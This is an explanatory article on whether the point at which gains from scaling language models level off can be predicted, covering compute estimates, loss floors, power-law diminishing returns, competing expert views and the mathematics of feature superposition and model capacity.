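# Can anyone predict when gains from scaling language models will level off?

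## Parameters, training data and loss, and what a plateau would be

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a piece of text, and it writes by choosing likely words one after another. ChatGPT and Claude both run on language models. Since 2020 developers have improved these models largely by scaling them, which means making the model larger, training it on more text and using more computation for the training. Larger models have generally predicted text better and been able to do more, and a great deal of money now depends on that trend continuing. Few people expect it to continue forever, but there is disagreement about whether anyone can predict when it will stop. The disagreement is harder to settle because people use the word "plateau" for at least four different things.

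### Parameters, tokens and compute

A model's size is its number of parameters, N. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, which *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (Our World in Data, 2026) calls "learnable variables or weights". They start at random values, so the model's first predictions are useless. The training program feeds in some text, compares the model's prediction with the actual next word, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The unit of text is the token, a word or a piece of a word, and D is the number of tokens used in training.

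Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations all this takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a simple way to estimate it. To process one token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again. That makes 6N operations per token, and over the whole of training

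C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The estimate leaves out some smaller terms but is good enough for most purposes. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³, operations. A machine performing a million billion operations per second would need about ten years to do that many.

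### How large the models are

Talk of "hundreds of billions of parameters" also comes from GPT-3. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes it as the largest known dense language model when it was unveiled, more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. "Dense" means that the model uses every parameter to process every token. Many later models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so their active parameter count is smaller than their total count. The active count determines the compute in the formula above, but in the tests in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), the total count was the better guide to how much a model knows.

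Model sizes have not risen steadily since. GPT-4, from 2023, reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. The leading models then shrank. The research group Epoch AI estimated about 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o and 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and correctly predicted that the shrinking would not last. In November 2025 Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, put Grok 3 and Grok 4 at 3 trillion parameters and the coming Grok 5 at 6 trillion, in remarks collected by the analyst Alan D. Thompson.

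For 2026 the figures are patchy, because the leading American companies mostly keep theirs secret. Li estimates sizes from outside by asking models some 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity, on the reasoning that a model cannot deduce an obscure fact and has to store it. The method is coarse: its 90 per cent range runs about threefold in either direction, so that an estimate of 3 trillion would be compatible with anything from 1 to 9. Among Chinese models, 钛媒体's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, a trade-press article from August 2026, gives 3.5 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 and 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. (The article also attributes Anthropic's Mythos model to OpenAI, so its numbers call for some caution.)

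For models of around 10 trillion parameters, the only evidence is announcements and rumours. Musk said in April 2026 that models of 6 and 10 trillion parameters were in training, but 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) reports that Grok 5 had still not appeared by early December. Free Press Journal's *ByteDance Is Reportedly Training A 10 Trillion-Parameter AI Model* cites an unconfirmed report that ByteDance is training a model of up to 10 trillion parameters. A leading model in 2026 probably has a few trillion parameters, roughly twenty times as many as GPT-3, though this estimate has a wide margin of error.

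### Loss and its floor

Developers use loss to measure how well a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Developers feed in the first three words and note how much probability the model gave to "chocolate" as the fourth. They do the same for each of the other tokens, take the negative natural logarithm of every probability, and average the results.

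Suppose the model assigned "really" a probability of 5 per cent, "like" 20 per cent and "chocolate" 2 per cent. The negative logarithms are 3.00, 1.61 and 3.91, and their average, 2.84, is the loss on those three tokens. A lower loss means better predictions. A correct token assigned a probability of 100 per cent would add nothing to the total, one assigned 50 per cent would add 0.69, and one assigned 1 per cent would add 4.61. If a better model doubled the probability of "chocolate" to 4 per cent and left the other two unchanged, the loss would fall to 2.61.

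Real measurements use a large body of text that the model did not see in training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published such measurements for the company's models. They are given as log-perplexity, which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats as equivalent to loss. According to the summary by overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the figures are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. From the first model to the last, the typical probability given to the right token (the geometric mean) rose from 37 to 47 per cent. These figures can't be compared with the 2.84 above or with another company's, because they were measured on OpenAI's own computer code. Scores also change with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, as Mowshowitz (2026)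 points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Loss cannot fall to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Someone who writes "I really like" may continue with "chocolate" or "music", and the first three words don't determine which. Similarly, the best predictor of a fair coin gives heads and tails 50 per cent each, so its loss is 0.69 on every toss, however large the model is. If the coin came up heads nine times in ten, the best predictor would give heads 90 per cent, and its average loss would be 0.33. A predictor that gave heads 99 per cent would have a higher average loss, 0.47, because its loss on the rare tails would be so large.

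The loss floor, E, is the lowest loss that any predictor could reach on a given text. A model's excess loss is its loss above E, which better models can still remove. E can be calculated for a coin but not for human writing, because nobody knows the true probabilities, so researchers estimate it from fitted curves. Kaplan and colleagues accepted in 2020 that performance must flatten out before loss reaches zero, but they saw no sign of flattening in their own results. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that Pachocki lists an "unknown floor" among the difficulties of using loss to set limits on AI development.

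### Why each improvement costs more than the last

As compute grows, excess loss tends to fall along a power law. On a power-law curve, multiplying the input by some factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. In symbols,

excess loss = A × C^(−α),

where A sets the height of the curve and the exponent α its steepness. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, work out what an improvement costs under such a law: to halve the excess loss, a developer must multiply compute by 2^(1/α). With an exponent of 0.5 that is a factor of 4. With an exponent of 0.1 it is 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

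Each halving of the excess loss requires scaling up by the same factor, but repeated cuts of equal size require a larger factor each time. The table shows this for cuts of 0.1, starting from an excess loss of 1.0 and using an exponent of 0.1 (a round number for illustration).

| Excess loss falls from | to | Compute grows by a factor of | Compute relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
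| 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 9.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 35 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 4.7 | 165 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 6.2 | 1,024 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 9.3 | about 9,500 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 18 | about 169,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 58 | about 9.8 million |

These are diminishing returns, and they appear from the first row. They are not a plateau, because the curve has no point at which the pattern changes. On ordinary axes a power law seems to level off towards the right-hand edge of the graph, wherever that edge is placed, but on logarithmic axes the same excess loss is a straight line. Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted the loss itself without a floor, found such lines over more than six orders of magnitude, with each doubling of parameters cutting loss by about 5 per cent.

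The trend continues only if parameters and tokens grow together. If either stays fixed, increasing the other brings smaller and smaller gains. Zhao and Ren show this with Pythia, a public family of research models. The small Pythia models levelled off as training tokens accumulated, while the one with 12 billion parameters kept improving. A single model can therefore level off even when larger models trained on more data would still improve.

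### Four things a plateau can mean

The first stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. This produces a base model, and developers report its loss. The second stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful answers or actions. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, this is how models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

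A plateau may mean that loss is close to its floor, so that even unlimited compute could reduce it only slightly. This kind of plateau is permanent for a given text. But a flat stretch in the record is not enough to establish it, as OpenAI's history illustrates. Mowshowitz reads the company's figures as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, estimates that loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and 0.156 a year after it. On these numbers, the earlier slow progress was not due to loss nearing its floor.

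Models' capabilities had meanwhile kept improving. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later OpenAI model that had much more reinforcement learning. Their pretraining losses were roughly the same, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. The loss record is open to some doubt, since the held-out text was small and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact (Mowshowitz, who reports this, thinks it unlikely). But the general point does not depend on OpenAI's data. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) measured the loss of 19 openly available models, corrected for their tokenizers, and estimated that at equal loss their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one number, still rose by about 6.9 points a year.

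"Plateau" can also refer to test scores that have stopped rising, which may happen because of the test itself. If a model answers 98 of 100 questions correctly, its successor can gain at most two points, however much better it is. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's review of public models in November 2026, describes abilities as both improving fast and getting harder to measure. The choice of test also matters when scores are well below the maximum. Epoch AI looked for a speed-up after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and found one in three of four measures of ability. On the fourth, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, scores continued along the same straight line as before.

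Another kind of plateau is in the return per unit of compute, where further gains are possible but not worth the price. In the table, a company at an excess loss of 0.3 could still reach 0.2 by using 58 times as much compute. Whether it would do so depends on the price of chips, what the better model would earn, and what else the compute could be used for. This plateau can therefore occur while the loss is far above its floor and the power law still holds, and it can end when chips get cheaper. The shrinking of models after 2023 was perhaps a mild case. Smaller models are cheaper to run, and for a time developers stopped adding parameters. According to The Decoder, the new models got similar results with far fewer of them.

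Finally, people may mean that progress per year has slowed. With an exponent of 0.1, a company that increases its compute tenfold every year removes about 21 per cent of its remaining excess loss each year. If it can only double its compute, it removes about 7 per cent. Annual progress would drop by two thirds, even though every new model would still fit the old power law exactly. Annual progress can also speed up. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning, during a period when OpenAI's pretraining loss was barely moving. To forecast a slowdown of this kind, one would have to know how fast the supply of chips, electricity and money will grow, as well as the scaling curve.

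## Four views on whether the plateau can be predicted

Opinions about when scaling will stop helping fall roughly into four groups. Some people think nobody can predict it, while others think researchers can forecast it within limits. A third group thinks the levelling-off is near or has already begun, and a fourth sees no sign of one. The groups overlap more than they appear to, partly because people often mean different things by a plateau. Several well-known figures have moved between groups.

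### Nobody can predict it

The simplest argument for this view runs as follows.

1. A leading language model has hundreds of billions of parameters, or more.
2. Nobody can count the concepts that so many parameters can hold.
3. Scaling helps because a larger model can hold more concepts, and it will stop helping when room for more is no longer useful.
4. Therefore nobody can say when scaling will stop helping.

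Premise 1 is true, and by 2026 it is an understatement. Premise 2 concerns the inside of models, where researchers can at least set some bounds. Premise 3 usually goes unstated, but the argument needs it to connect our ignorance about concepts to the gains from scaling. Even with Premise 3, the conclusion follows only if counting concepts is the only way to forecast when those gains will end.

That assumption is weak, because capacity is only one of the things that can run out. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay based on experience training models, compares a model to a telescope. The number of parameters corresponds to the aperture and the amount of training data to the exposure time, and increasing either brings out finer detail. A model stops learning when it has no capacity left, when the useful signal becomes so faint that it forgets as fast as it learns, or when there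 is no new data. If we knew that usable text would run out in 2030, that would set a latest date for gains from adding text, however many concepts a model can hold. Predicting the exact date would require knowing every limit.

A better-supported version of the view concerns abilities. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argues that a model's overall loss is highly predictable but its particular abilities are not. Everyone who wrote the paper was then at Anthropic, including Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Dario Amodei, who had worked on the scaling laws at OpenAI. Loss is an average over a broad range of text. Any one task covers a tiny part of that range, so performance on it can change abruptly while the average moves smoothly. The paper compares this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a given day than for a season.

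One of their examples is the addition of three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of the sums right. The model with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar jump on a broad multiple-choice exam. Models under 6 billion parameters scored below 30 per cent, barely better than guessing, while the full model of 280 billion scored 60 per cent. Anyone extrapolating from the small models would have missed both jumps. But the jumps may look sharper than they were. OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and the 8 per cent at 13 billion was already a sign of improvement.

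Ganguli and colleagues also point out that people can type anything into a language model, so nobody can list its abilities, even after training. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic. This seems a better reason for pessimism than the parameter count, since it would apply to a small model too. But it concerns predictions of what models can do, and Ganguli and colleagues' only reservation about predicting loss is that its floor is unknown.

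Researchers still cannot reliably predict a model's abilities from its loss. When OpenAI published its loss record in November 2026, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (quoted by Mowshowitz). Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, explain why such predictions are missing. The claim that error rates fall as a power law of compute is precise enough to be proven false, but the claim that new abilities will emerge as error rates fall doesn't specify which abilities or when.

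### Researchers can forecast it within limits

The case for forecasting rests on how regular the loss curves have been. Ganguli and colleagues, who hold this view about loss, compare parameters, data and training time to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, which have to increase in proportion. They say this regularity made model-building less like trial and error and closer to engineering, since a company can work out the resources needed to reach a given loss and compare their cost with the value of the result.

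In an early test, GPT-3's loss was close to what the trend in smaller models predicted, even though it was much larger than GPT-2, as the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen noted at the time in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). Forecasters such as Epoch AI combine these trends with projections of how much compute, electricity and data developers can get. Kaplan and colleagues calculated a point beyond which their trends would have to fail. Some legal scholars have based policy arguments on the same regularity. Caputo (2025) argues that under the pretraining approach, regulators could watch a company's compute and energy use and predict roughly what kind of advance its next model would be.

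*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates attainable test scores rather than typical ones, because scores also depend on what developers do after pretraining. Using about 7,000 models, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve so that 98 per cent of models score below it at each level of compute. At 10²⁴ operations, about three times GPT-3's training compute, the curve gives 83 per cent on a test of following instructions and 54 per cent on hard mathematics problems.

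They then fitted the curve to older models and checked it against newer ones. On four of six tests, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics the boundary kept rising, so the curve fitted to older models was too low.

This is good evidence that forecasts can stay accurate over time, but weaker evidence about a plateau. Zhang and colleagues compared old and new models only at levels of compute that both groups covered, to avoid extrapolating. An S-curve also always levels off, so a good fit doesn't show that ability will level off where the curve does.

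### Levelling-off is near, or has begun

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a well-known case for this in a 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He argued that scaling laws are observed regularities that might stop holding, like the steady shrinking of transistors, and that the quantities they track do not measure real comprehension. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in a 2025 essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, that adding compute had become an unreliable way to improve performance, since small models now often beat much larger ones from a few years before.

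Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, came to this position after holding the opposite one. In 2020, Branwen had named him and Amodei as people who believed in scaling when Google's laboratories did not. In a December 2024 talk, Sutskever said that pretraining as then practised would end because computers keep improving while the stock of text, limited to a single internet, does not grow with them. This is a narrower claim than "scaling is over", since it concerns only the supply of text for pretraining, and Sutskever expected progress to continue through other methods.

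The talk came at a discouraging time. Transformer, a publication about AI, describes headlines in late 2024 that called scaling dead, and says GPT-4.5 disappointed many people when it came out in February 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5, a very large model, worse at coding than a Claude model already on sale.

*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* describes how abilities could level off while loss kept falling, although its author thinks scaling works. Text from the open web contains a lot of gossip, forum chat and advertising, and very little advanced mathematics. Early in training, almost anything that improves a model's predictions also improves its mathematics. Later, the model is mostly learning the habits of forum users, and further reductions in loss do very little for the abilities the developer wants. The remedy is to train on text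 closer to those abilities.

That also suggests another reading of Hooker's observation. A small model trained on well-chosen text can beat an older, larger one trained on worse text, but this doesn't show how a large model would do on the better text. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* attributes much of the success of recent small models to their data.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raises a different doubt, about reinforcement learning, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were training models on particular office skills, such as making a consultant's slides. Patel argues that the companies would not need to teach these skills one by one if they expected models soon to learn as people do and to automate AI research. The inference is reasonable but indirect, since a company might also teach slide-making because customers pay for it.

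OpenAI's 2026 results, in which loss fell much faster than before, are evidence against the view that gains from pretraining had already levelled off. The gains could still level off later.

### No levelling-off is in sight

Branwen's 2020 essay is still the fullest statement of this view. The strong form of the scaling hypothesis is that, once researchers have a design that scales, they need only train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied training data.

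The argument depends on what the remaining loss consists of. Branwen uses bits per character, a measure like loss but in different units. A program guessing at random needs 8 bits. One that has learned how common each letter is needs about 5, and one that can spell needs 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, its sentences begin to make sense. After that, the savings become tiny while the understanding behind them grows. For example, always choosing the right pronoun for a woman called Janelle saves less than 0.02 bits per character. People reach about 0.7 on Branwen's figures, so the last few tenths of a bit must contain everything the models still get wrong, including their failures of reasoning. If that is right, gains in ability need not shrink as gains in loss do.

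Branwen has since cast doubt on part of this. A later essay, *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, lists as an unsolved puzzle that even the small GPT-2 seems to predict text better than people do, while doing far worse than people at real tasks. If so, the human score at predicting text cannot mark the point at which a model matches human ability. Branwen still regards deep learning as probably the final approach to AI, but proposes a major change in how to scale it, which is to train extremely large models for relatively few steps on small, carefully filtered text datasets.

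Branwen had changed position before. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (2024), Branwen recalls dismissing the idea in the 2000s as "magical thinking", because algorithms were difficult and nobody could get them by buying computers. Even in 2020 Branwen, one of the most attentive observers of scaling, expected the curves to bend at around 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 went well past that with no bend, and a follow-up two years later, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, judged that the hypothesis was holding up.

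Branwen was as unsure in 2020 as Yudkowsky is now about what a lower loss would bring. In the essay, Branwen projected that up to a thousand times more compute would lower the loss from GPT-3's 1.73 to about 1.24, but wrote "I don't know" about what abilities this would add. Branwen reasoned from the leap between GPT-2 and GPT-3, during which loss had supposedly halved from 3.3. But the 3.3 uses logarithms to base 2, while the 1.73 comes from a formula that, like OpenAI's other scaling work, appears to use natural logarithms. In matching units, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the loss fell by roughly a quarter. The same striking change in ability therefore came with a smaller change in loss, which makes it even harder to infer ability from loss.

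OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has become more definite over 2026. When GPT-5.5 was released, he called recent progress slow and promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. In November, according to overfeed.news's summary of his post on loss, he wrote that an avalanche of pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027, and that further transformative capabilities should appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, has called on developers to "pace the frontier", which would make little sense if progress were about to stop by itself. Both lead research at companies that depend on investors believing in further progress. Still, Pachocki backed his forecast with internal measurements that, by his own account, also help OpenAI's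 competitors.

Raschka, who had been saying since 2025 that pretraining was not plateauing, took those measurements as confirmation, but wanted to see them plotted against training compute. The graph shows that loss has not plateaued so far, but because it plots loss against dates, it cannot show whether each unit of compute still reduces loss as much as it used to.

### Why size alone does not make a system unpredictable

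The premise-by-premise argument goes from "too many parts to count" to "impossible to predict". A litre of air is a counterexample. It contains about 25 billion trillion molecules, too many to follow individually, yet a short formula predicts how its pressure changes when someone heats or squeezes it.

The large number helps prediction, because the random variation in an average of n independent contributions shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In a hundred coin tosses, the share of heads typically differs from one half by 5 percentage points; in a million tosses, it differs by 0.05 points. For the molecules in a litre of air, the relative variation is below one part in a hundred billion. Loss is also an average, and it has followed a regular pattern.

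But a neural network is not much like a gas, because molecules move almost independently, whereas training adjusts parameters so that they work together. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* mentions that in an infinitely wide network with certain starting values, the activity of the parts averages out, leaving a nearly trivial form of learning. The network that most resembles a gas would therefore make a poor language model. Researchers have observed that scaling laws are regular, but this regularity does not follow from the number of parameters.

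A smooth average can also hide uneven progress. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) compares models trained with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations across areas of knowledge and varieties of English, among other things. Extra compute closed some performance gaps and left others unchanged or wider. Progress on one kind of material could level off some time before the average showed it clearly.

The most important limit is the range of the measurements. Someone who had measured steam at ordinary pressure only between 200 and 110 degrees Celsius would see its volume shrink steadily as it cooled, and would expect it to lose about another 5 per cent on the way down to 90 degrees. In fact it would condense at 100 degrees and shrink more than a thousandfold. The prediction would fail, despite accurate measurements and an enormous number of molecules, because it extrapolated beyond the temperatures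 observed.

Forecasters of scaling always have to extrapolate, because the model they care about goes beyond all existing ones. The conditions that smooth scaling depends on may also change. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* lists several, including data with ever finer detail to learn and a training method that remains stable at large sizes, and any of these could become a bottleneck. Physicists can predict when steam will condense because they have watched it happen and understand the forces between molecules, but nobody has a comparable theory of where a loss curve must break, meaning change slope. A break can also be an improvement. A line drawn through OpenAI's losses before the 2026 break that Cotra and Denain identified would have been far too pessimistic.

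### Impossible, uncertain, or a matter of odds

"Nobody can predict it" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

Taken strictly, this view means that nothing we know makes one date for the plateau more likely than another. This is hard to defend. Laplace's rule of succession, an old way to estimate odds from a track record, gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that something that has worked n times out of n will work the next time. Kaplan and colleagues' power law held over about six successive tenfold increases in compute. If each counts as a trial, the law has a 7 in 8 chance of holding for the next one and a 7 in 10 chance of holding for the next three. These numbers are crude because they assume that the next tenfold increase resembles the earlier ones. Someone worried about running out of text would reject that assumption, but they would be giving a reason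 to change the odds, and so would already be making a forecast.

A more modest claim is that nobody can predict the plateau confidently. The evidence may favour some dates over others and still leave a range of ten years or more. The difficulty of extrapolation and the record of people who changed their minds both support this claim. More data or a better theory could narrow the range.

Another view is that the plateau can only be forecast as a probability. Such forecasts can still be useful, and insurers rely on them. But a forecaster of scaling has to estimate the odds, whereas a roulette player knows them exactly. The estimates are also hard to check. If a forecaster gives many events a 30 per cent chance, about three in ten should happen, but there have been very few plateaus in language models to count.

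### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about facts. One factual question is whether the number of parameters limits how many concepts a model can hold and, if so, whether leading models are near that limit. If researchers can put an upper bound on the number of concepts, the second premise of the argument from uncountable concepts fails. If models are also far below that bound, a lack of capacity is unlikely to stop the gains.

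Another question is whether the curves measured so far show where the loss floor lies, and whether there is any warning before a break. Forecasting from scaling laws requires at least one of these to be true. Branwen and Pachocki need less, since they can point to a curve that is still falling, but that evidence supports them only until the next break.

The views also differ on how far ability depends on loss. Pachocki expects new abilities to come with lower loss, and Marcus doubts that such measures capture what matters. Ivanov's results for open models lie in between. The yearly rise in scores at equal loss was about 52 per cent of the best open models' overall improvement, and the result was similar whether loss was measured on code or on web text. A plateau in loss might therefore slow the growth of ability without ending it.

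The last question is when data, compute and money will run short, and whether anything can replace them. Sutskever's argument depends on text running out before developers find a substitute. Forecasts like Epoch AI's depend on projecting each supply well enough to tell which will run short first.

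## Whether parameter count limits how many concepts a model can hold

Nobody can count the concepts in a trained model, but it is easier to find a limit on their number. That limit depends on what "hold" means, because a model needs far fewer parameters to represent a concept than to compute whether the concept applies.

### Two features in one number

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the layer's width, which is 12,288 in GPT-3. The technical counterpart of a concept is a feature, a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "this text is in French" or "this text mentions a dog". If every feature needed its own number, a layer of GPT-3 could represent at most 12,288 features.

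However, features can share numbers, which researchers call superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share one number. In their example, the number is +1 if the text is in French, −1 if it mentions a dog, and 0 if neither is true. To check for French, the network replaces any negative value with zero, a standard step known as ReLU, and a positive result then indicates French. To check for a dog, it flips the sign first and then does the same. The scheme fails only when a French text mentions a dog, because +1 and −1 cancel and the network detects neither.

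Suppose the French and dog features are each present in 1 per cent of texts, independently of each other. A network that uses the number only for French makes an average of one error per hundred texts, because it misses the dog feature whenever it is present. A network that uses the number for both makes two errors when the features coincide, which happens on average once in ten thousand texts, so it makes fifty times fewer errors. In general, if each feature is present with probability p, sharing the number produces an average of 2p² errors per text and reserving it produces p, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half.

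Superposition therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning each is absent most of the time. It also needs a nonlinear step such as ReLU. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout of the shared number recovers only half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements on their own. They gave a network five features of unequal importance and only two numbers to store them in. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

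No readout can tell some combinations of concepts apart. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use colours as an example. Red, green and blue are three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and a mixture is the sum of its arrows. A dark red made of one third red then lands on the same point as a salmon made of full red with two thirds each of green and blue, so the point alone isn't enough to identify the colour. Limiting mixtures to at most two of the three colours removes the ambiguity, but it also rules out salmon and white.

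In the toy networks, doubling the width doubled the number of features learned. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this would carry over to real models.

### How many directions fit in a layer

In a layer of width n, a feature is a direction in n-dimensional space. At most n directions can be perpendicular to one another, but many more can be nearly perpendicular. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they coincide. Overlap measures interference: if two features overlap by 0.1, then when one is present, a tenth of its strength shows up in the reading of the other.

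Random directions give a simple estimate of how many will fit.

1. Two random directions in n dimensions have an average overlap of zero, and its typical size is 1/√n. For GPT-3's width that is about 0.009.
2. The probability that their overlap exceeds ε, in either direction, is at most 2 × exp(−ε²n/2).
3. N directions form about N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap by more than ε is at most N² × exp(−ε²n/2).
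4. This stays below one as long as N is below exp(ε²n/4), so at least one arrangement of that many directions has no pair over the limit.

The table applies the formula to a width of 12,288.

| Largest overlap allowed | Random directions that fit |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 2,200 |
| 0.07 | about 3.4 million |
| 0.1 | about 2 × 10¹³ |
| 0.2 | about 10⁵³ |

Doubling the permitted overlap from 0.05 to 0.1 multiplies the number of directions by ten billion. The formula gives a lower bound based on random directions, and careful arrangements can fit more. At 0.05, for example, it gives fewer than the 12,288 perpendicular directions that fit with no overlap at all. A layer therefore has room for an enormous number of features, but only if the model can tolerate the interference between them.

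Whether a model can read a feature accurately depends on how many features are present at once, because their interference adds up. With 300 present and random overlaps of about 0.009, the noise in reading any one feature is typically 0.009 × √300, or 0.16, which is small next to a true value of 1. If 300 overlaps of 0.1 all had the same sign, the noise would be 30. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove results for both the typical and the worst case. Ignoring constants, their formulas for a billion features in a layer as wide as GPT-3's allow roughly 600 features at once if nearly all combinations must be readable, but only about 24 (for random directions) if every combination must be.

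On average, the directions in trained models interfere with each other fairly close to as little as random directions do. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) examined 40 published sets of directions from trained models. The average squared interference was between 0.6 and 20 per cent above the theoretical minimum, which random directions almost reach. But in all 40 sets, the worst-placed feature became unreadable by linear methods with fewer features present than in a random set of the same shape. The estimate from random directions is therefore somewhat too optimistic for real models.

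### Several meanings of capacity

Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that researchers have called capacity, and these lead to very different answers. One is based on each feature's share of a dimension, which shrinks as other features overlap with that feature. Two opposite features have half a dimension each, and the five in the pentagon have two fifths each. The shares can never add up to more than n, so by this measure a layer's capacity is its width, even when it stores exponentially many features.

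Other definitions depend on the decoder, the procedure that reads the features back. For a single linear readout to work on every combination of features, the layer's width must grow roughly with the square of the number of features present at once. With a decoder that searches for a small set of features that would explain the layer's activations, the width only has to grow roughly in proportion to that number. The next layer of a network cannot run a long search, because it is a linear step followed by a simple nonlinear one. So a layer may contain features that a researcher with a good decoder could recover but that the model itself cannot easily use.

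The precision of the numbers matters too. A single number with unlimited decimal places could encode a whole library, so width alone doesn't limit information, but real computers round numbers to finite precision. If each of the 12,288 numbers in a GPT-3 layer's output could take 16 distinguishable values, each would carry 4 bits, for a total of 49,152 bits. On counting alone, that would be enough to specify which 300 features were present out of about 10⁵¹, so this limit is too high to be useful. A meaningful limit would have to account for what the model does with its features.

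### Why computing features takes more room

To represent a feature, a model only needs room to store its value, but to compute that value from other features, it also needs parameters that specify how. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, found a limit on such computation by counting how many different behaviours a set of parameters can specify.

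The paper's main example is a network that computes a list of ANDs. It has m′ outputs, each of which is on if two particular inputs are both on, such as "in French" and "mentions a dog". Networks with the same design behave differently only if their parameters differ, and B bits of parameters have 2^B possible settings. If the design must be able to produce any of K different behaviours, then 2^B must be at least K, so B must be at least log₂ K.

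Even with the m′ pairs fixed, the outputs can come in m′! different orders (m′ × (m′ − 1) × … × 1). Order matters because the next layer identifies each output by its position. Three outputs have 6 orders, so the parameters need at least 3 bits. Ten outputs have 3,628,800 orders and need at least 22 bits. For large m′ the minimum is close to m′ × log₂ m′ bits, and for a million outputs it is about 18.5 million bits. The result also holds, with a smaller constant, for networks that give wrong answers on a fixed share of inputs, provided that share is less than half.

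If each parameter carries a fixed number of bits, computing m′ features requires on the order of m′ log m′ parameters. A layer connecting n neurons to n others has n² parameters, so a network with a few such layers can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features.

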